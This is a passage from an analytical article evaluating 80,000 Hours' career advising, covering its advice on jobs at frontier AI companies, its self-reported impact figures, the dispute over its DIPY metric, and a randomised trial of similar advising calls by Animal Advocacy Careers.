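When the questioner asked whether the checks would continue without him, Lawsen pointed out that Hutchinson still led the team and said he would still give some feedback. Hutchinson has since moved to the podcast. In its 2026 advert, 80,000 Hours tells new advisors that their manager can't sit in on every call, so they must speak up when one goes badly. It also says that in these conversations "the goal is often to change how someone thinks about a problem", whereas in 2023 the advisors put more stress on helping people think things through for themselves. Review by someone else matters more when advisors try harder to change people's minds.

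### Referrals to AI companies

Some advisees go on to work for the companies that build the most powerful AI. The 80,000 Hours advising page quotes praise from five people, one of whom works at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind. Critics argue that sending talented people to such companies speeds up the AI development that 80,000 Hours considers dangerous.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the EA Forum, extends this argument to safety jobs. It argues that no company has a workable way to make smarter-than-human AI act as people intend, and that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. An agreement with the company might also prevent a researcher from taking an important discovery elsewhere. The post concludes that all of this work is irresponsible on balance, because nobody knows at what point the models will become catastrophically dangerous.

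80,000 Hours accepts part of the criticism. Its current advice is in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023), last substantially revised in August 2024. Koehler (2024) explained that events over the previous year had made the organisation more concerned about jobs at these companies. Its recommendation is "it's complicated". It thinks the overwhelming majority of roles at the leading companies probably speed up progress toward dangerous systems, which it calls a very powerful reason not to take them. It advises people to avoid research on more powerful models, and jobs in areas such as sales, communications and operations, unless they trust the company enough to want it to succeed.

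It makes an exception for jobs meant specifically to reduce the risks. These include technical safety research, some governance work, writing and applying a company's safety policies, and protecting its models from theft. People in these jobs can use stronger models and more computing power than they could outside the company, and they work alongside the people whose behaviour they want to influence.

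Even safety research can speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, made models easier to control but arguably also sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but acknowledges that people disagree strongly about which research does. This is the main point of disagreement between 80,000 Hours and the forum post. 80,000 Hours consulted people it regards as experts in three surveys, but neither side can measure the effect of one more safety researcher.

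80,000 Hours gives little weight to the common defence that someone else would take the job anyway. A job offer is some evidence that a person would do the work better than the next candidate, which increases the harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent.

The same dispute has affected the job board. In 2024, critics asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI, partly because a public listing reaches people who know little about the company's record. 80,000 Hours kept OpenAI on the board but limited its listings to information security and direct safety work. A call suits this kind of decision better because an advisor can ask about the exact role and how easily the person could leave.

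In a note to the article, 80,000 Hours discloses a connection to Anthropic and OpenAI. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The funder's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both companies. This doesn't show that the advice is biased, but it is a good reason to get a second opinion before accepting a job at either company.

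80,000 Hours advises people who do take such a job to keep friends outside the company, watch for changes in the role and have enough savings to quit. It also lists places to work on the same risks with fewer of these drawbacks, including the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research.

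## What the reported results show

Advisees rate their calls highly. According to 80,000 Hours, the average usefulness rating on a scale from 1 to 7 stayed between 5.88 and 6.03 in every year from 2020 to 2024 and was highest in 2024. On its advising page in November 2026, 80,000 Hours also states that 95% of advisees would recommend advising to a friend and that 76% reported moving to a career plan with more impact.

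80,000 Hours gives no response rate for any of these figures, and no sample size or date for the two percentages. It was already using the same percentages in November 2025. In September 2026, it still introduced them with "Of the thousands of people we've advised", which could suggest that thousands of people had answered.

The page's count of people advised rose from over 5,000 to over 8,000 in autumn 2026, probably as a late correction. Calls from 2020 to 2024 add up to 5,362, and those planned for 2025 and 2026 bring the total to roughly 8,000, although some people have had more than one call. The two percentages didn't change when the count did, which suggests that they come from an older survey.

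The missing response rate makes the published figure hard to interpret. Suppose 80,000 Hours had surveyed 1,000 advisees, 300 had replied, and 228 (76%) had changed their plans. The true share could then be anywhere from 23%, if none of the other 700 had changed theirs, to 93%, if all of them had. People who found a call useful have more reason to answer a survey about it, so the published figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

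The 76% also depends on what advisees consider higher impact. Someone who leaves a call persuaded that AI is the most pressing problem will see a move into AI safety as an improvement, but someone who disagrees may not. Advisees who change their plans also don't always end up in a different job.

Even a perfect survey of advisees wouldn't show what they would have done without the call. People who apply for careers advice are often already thinking about a change, and some would have made it anyway. To find out how many, 80,000 Hours would need to compare advisees with similar people who didn't get a call.

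The stories on the advising page give some idea of what a good outcome looks like. Rosie Campbell directly credits advising for a job as assistant director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Zac Kenton, now at Google DeepMind, says introductions played a big part in getting an internship at the research institute MILA. Cullen O'Keefe, who was already heavily involved in effective altruism, says the advice showed that more jobs were open than it had seemed. But 80,000 Hours chose these stories, so they can't show how common such outcomes are.

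### Ratings of the AI advisor

Users of the AI advisor gave it an average rating of 6.0 out of 7 across 911 responses, Addison and colleagues reported in September 2026. Human calls averaged 6.03 in 2024, but the two ratings measure different things. Advisees rate how useful their call was, while chatbot users rate how they are finding the experience. The chatbot users are asked after its fourth message, when they may have been chatting for only a few minutes, and anyone who gives up sooner never sees the question.

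The raters also differ. Advisees have passed selection and usually prepared for the call, while some chatbot users may only want to try it out. The 6.0 rating is good evidence that people who stay for four messages like the chatbot, but it is very little evidence about whether the chatbot could replace a call.

### The 2022 user survey

80,000 Hours published more detail about outcomes from its 2022 user survey, which had 2,138 respondents and covered the whole organisation, not just advising.

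| Result | People | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact | 1,021 | 48% |
| Made a criteria-based plan change | 266 | 12% |
| Staff judged the change moderately impressive | 69 | 3% |
| Staff judged the change most impressive | 19 | 1% |
| Said 80,000 Hours had reduced their impact | 26 | 1% |

A criteria-based plan change means that a person has taken a different job or graduate course, and that there was at least a 30% chance they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. This is stricter than asking whether someone's plans have changed, but it still counts changes that would probably have happened anyway. If all 266 people were exactly at the 30% threshold, 80,000 Hours would have caused about 80 of the changes. Respondents most often named the website as the most important influence, so advising accounts for only part of the total.

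The survey's sample was far from random, and the way 80,000 Hours recruited it would tend to bring in satisfied users. 80,000 Hours invited anyone who had ever interacted with it, and said the survey would take about 20 minutes. It promoted the survey through its newsletter, podcast and social media, and emailed all the advisees in its database. It also emailed people it had already recorded as successes, and team leaders wrote personally to people their programmes had influenced. 80,000 Hours also made some effort to hear from others, contacting some rejected applicants and people who had given it good or bad feedback.

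Many respondents had other influences on their careers. In the same survey, 61% had heard of effective altruism before they came across 80,000 Hours, and 59% said the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their plans. Far more respondents named 80,000 Hours as the most influential resource than named the Centre for Effective Altruism, which only 7% put first. Still, people are not very good at working out which of several influences made the difference.

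The 26 people who reported harm mostly described feeling demoralised or choosing work that suited them badly. Koehler said harm seemed dramatically less common than benefit, but she cautioned against taking the comparison at face value because of selection effects (unhappy users may not reply).

Some harm also takes years to appear. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* page, last updated in early 2023, describes a call before 2019 in which an advisor was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The advisee published research to advance their career and later regretted it, because they thought it might contribute to dangerous technologies. Just after the call, the advisee could easily have rated it highly.

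### How much credit to claim

80,000 Hours has overestimated its own influence before. Its 2018 review used a points system called impact-adjusted significant plan changes. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at its main funder, asked some of the people behind the highest-scoring changes in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some credited it with a significantly smaller role than it had claimed. She estimated that 80,000 Hours' impact on the changes it tracked was half what the review had claimed.

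80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it found in 2019, and said it had been "overly credulous about how easy it is to cause career changes". Five of its former top cases failed the new standard. The error was greatest for people who already had ties to effective altruism, because the movement often helps people change careers without 80,000 Hours. Many advisees still have such ties, since the organisation prefers applicants who know its ideas. Staff had also looked into the 2018 cases individually, so a percentage that comes straight from advisees calls for even more caution.

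The organisation responded by spending about one person-year of work on two new systems. One was the criteria-based count, and the other examined a small number of "top plan changes" in depth, because 80,000 Hours thought these accounted for most of its impact. *80,000 Hours Nov 2020 annual review* (Todd, 2021) reported 188 criteria-based plan changes and a net gain of 11 top plan changes, again for the whole organisation.

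Todd also reported that 2018 and 2019 had probably produced fewer plan changes than 2017, despite a higher budget. One possible explanation in the full review was that advisors had encouraged AI safety work more forcefully in 2017. The review acknowledged that this had probably pushed some people too hard. More plan changes therefore do not always mean better advice.

80,000 Hours got some idea of how advising helps from the in-depth cases. It concluded that introductions to people and jobs added the most value, followed by encouragement and then basic checks on a person's plan. If so, an advisor's contacts may matter more than their advice.

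### The DIPY and the dispute over it

80,000 Hours used the in-depth cases to estimate its impact in discounted, impact-adjusted peak years (DIPYs). One DIPY is roughly the value of one year of work at the peak of a promising person's career, with later work discounted. Forum user EdoArad quoted the full definition under Todd's post. Its examples of a promising person include a postdoc working on a top problem at one of the world's 30 best universities, and a machine learning PhD student at one of the top three who plans to work on AI safety or policy.

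In a simplified example with invented numbers, ten people change careers after a call, eight to AI safety and two to animal welfare. Each has 20 peak years ahead, there is a 25% chance that the call caused the change, and the discount for time halves the value. That gives 20 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 2.5 years per person before any adjustment for impact. The total depends on how much a year of work in each cause is worth.

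| View of the two causes | Weight for AI safety | Weight for animal welfare | Total DIPYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety is worth ten times as much | 1 | 0.1 | 20.5 |
| Animal welfare is worth ten times as much | 0.1 | 1 | 7 |
| The AI safety jobs do some harm | −0.2 | 0.1 | −3.5 |

The same ten people have made the same ten changes in every row, and Tan objected to the measure for this reason. He appreciated the thought behind it but said it depended critically on the adjustment for impact, which can vary enormously between causes. If someone doubts that AGI is coming, or thinks that sending people into AI makes things worse, the total could be zero or well below it. Tan concluded that it would be hard to convince an outside funder that 80,000 Hours was cost-effective.

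Koehler had already said that the estimates were very rough and that 80,000 Hours didn't put much weight on them. Jamie Harris, who had designed the impact evaluation for Animal Advocacy Careers and run into similar problems there, agreed that outsiders would struggle to interpret such a measure. But he thought it was still worth tracking for an organisation's own decisions. Tan accepted the approach in theory but wanted the weights for each cause worked out in much more detail.

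Harris and Tan are both right, because they have different uses in mind. An organisation that has already decided AI is the top problem can use DIPYs to choose between advising and a podcast. DIPYs are little help to a donor who hasn't decided, who would learn more from the unweighted number of career changes in each cause and the estimated chance that 80,000 Hours caused each change.

### What 80,000 Hours has published since

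Over time, 80,000 Hours has published less about its impact. Its 2019 review ran to 109 pages, the 2020 review to 42 and the review of 2021 and 2022 to 14, not counting appendices. In the summary of that last review, 80,000 Hours reported growth in podcast listening, job board clicks and calls, but did not give the number of plan changes. It put the user survey in an appendix.

When readers asked about this on the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours said the survey was the best measure it could share publicly. Staff had not repeated the case studies or DIPY estimates since 2020. They had roughly updated their cost-effectiveness analysis internally but hadn't prioritised publishing the update. They thought the organisation was achieving less per staff member than before, but weren't sure how much less.

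Brenton Mayer, who had led impact evaluation, explained the problems with DIPYs. The estimates took hundreds of hours and lagged behind events by years. They also required many judgement calls, and staff often disagreed with each other and with their own earlier ratings. Most came from interviews in which people spoke to 80,000 Hours staff and might have given kinder answers than they would to a stranger. The organisation couldn't publish these interviews. He said donors tended to give such analyses little weight or preferred to do their own.

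These are good reasons to stop relying on one number, but publishing simpler information would have avoided many of these problems. For example, 80,000 Hours could report how many advisees it surveyed a year after their calls, how many replied and how many had changed jobs.

The advising table in 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025 includes only applications, calls and usefulness ratings. The organisation said it had stopped tracking some earlier measures. It also warned that the review was more positive than it would otherwise have been, partly because problems are harder to write about clearly in a short document. The review includes placements through the job board and headhunting, but these don't measure what calls achieve.

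80,000 Hours also cites the 2024 EA Survey, in which 34% of respondents named the organization among the largest influences on their ability to have a positive impact. Only personal connections were named more often. This evidence is somewhat more independent, because 80,000 Hours didn't choose whom to ask. But the survey covers people already in the effective altruism movement and doesn't separate the influence of the advising calls from that of the website or podcast.

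80,000 Hours still evaluates its work internally and sometimes acts on disappointing results. After an analysis in 2025 suggested that its advertising wasn't attracting promising users cheaply enough, it planned to cut annual marketing spending from about $3 million to about $1 million. It has also hired someone to study the impact of its programmes full-time. If it has done an equivalent analysis for advising, outsiders can't check it.

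### A randomised trial of similar calls

Animal Advocacy Careers has directly tested what difference advising calls make. In a preregistered trial, it offered calls of about an hour, similar in style to those of 80,000 Hours. It randomly selected 68 of 134 applicants for an invitation, and 62 of them had a call. The other 66 applicants got an apology and no call. Because the selection was random, the two groups should have been about equally motivated at the start.

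Six months after people applied, the charity surveyed both groups on four measures, including their attitudes and career plans. It found no effect on attitudes, and the difference in career plans was not statistically significant, but it interpreted the results as tentative evidence that the calls helped. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, but none were statistically significant.

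A trial this small could easily miss a real benefit. With 134 people, it would reliably detect only an effect of about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary) or more, even if everyone answered. The charity had expected better results, although it later decided it hadn't thought carefully enough about what the scores would mean.

Many people didn't answer the second survey, and more of them were in the group that got no calls. David Reinstein, who had given feedback on the study, thought this was a serious problem. He recalled that the people who remained in the two groups differed in ways the calls couldn't have caused. The missing replies could make the trial understate the benefit of a call, if only the most determined rejected applicants replied, or overstate it, if advisees who had made progress were more willing to reply than those who hadn't.

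The charity also compared people's jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied. This method doesn't require anyone to answer a survey, and the data isn't affected by a wish to please the adviser. The charity found the results promising, but judging the jobs was subjective and most people had had little time to change jobs. Reinstein recommended following people for longer and using a rater who didn't know who had been invited.

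The trial makes it somewhat more plausible that a single call can affect a career, but 80,000 Hours can't use it to estimate how large the effect of its own calls is. The trial concerned work for animals, while most people who talk to 80,000 Hours are interested in AI safety, which has different employers and very competitive entry routes. 80,000 Hours also selects its advisees much more strictly. That could make its calls more effective if it picks people who need an introduction or encouragement, or less effective if it picks people who would have entered the field without help.

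Animal Advocacy Careers guessed that calls most helped people who were keen to help animals but new to effective altruism, and perhaps also experienced professionals who could fill difficult roles. 80,000 Hours now looks for such professionals, but its preference for applicants who have done the reading puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

80,000 Hours could run a better trial than this one because it already turns away thousands of people a year. It could take 800 applicants close to its bar for acceptance, offer calls to a random half and check everyone's jobs two years later. With good follow-up, a trial of that size could detect an effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The 400 calls would take one advisor about a year, according to the advisors' 2023 estimate of their workload.
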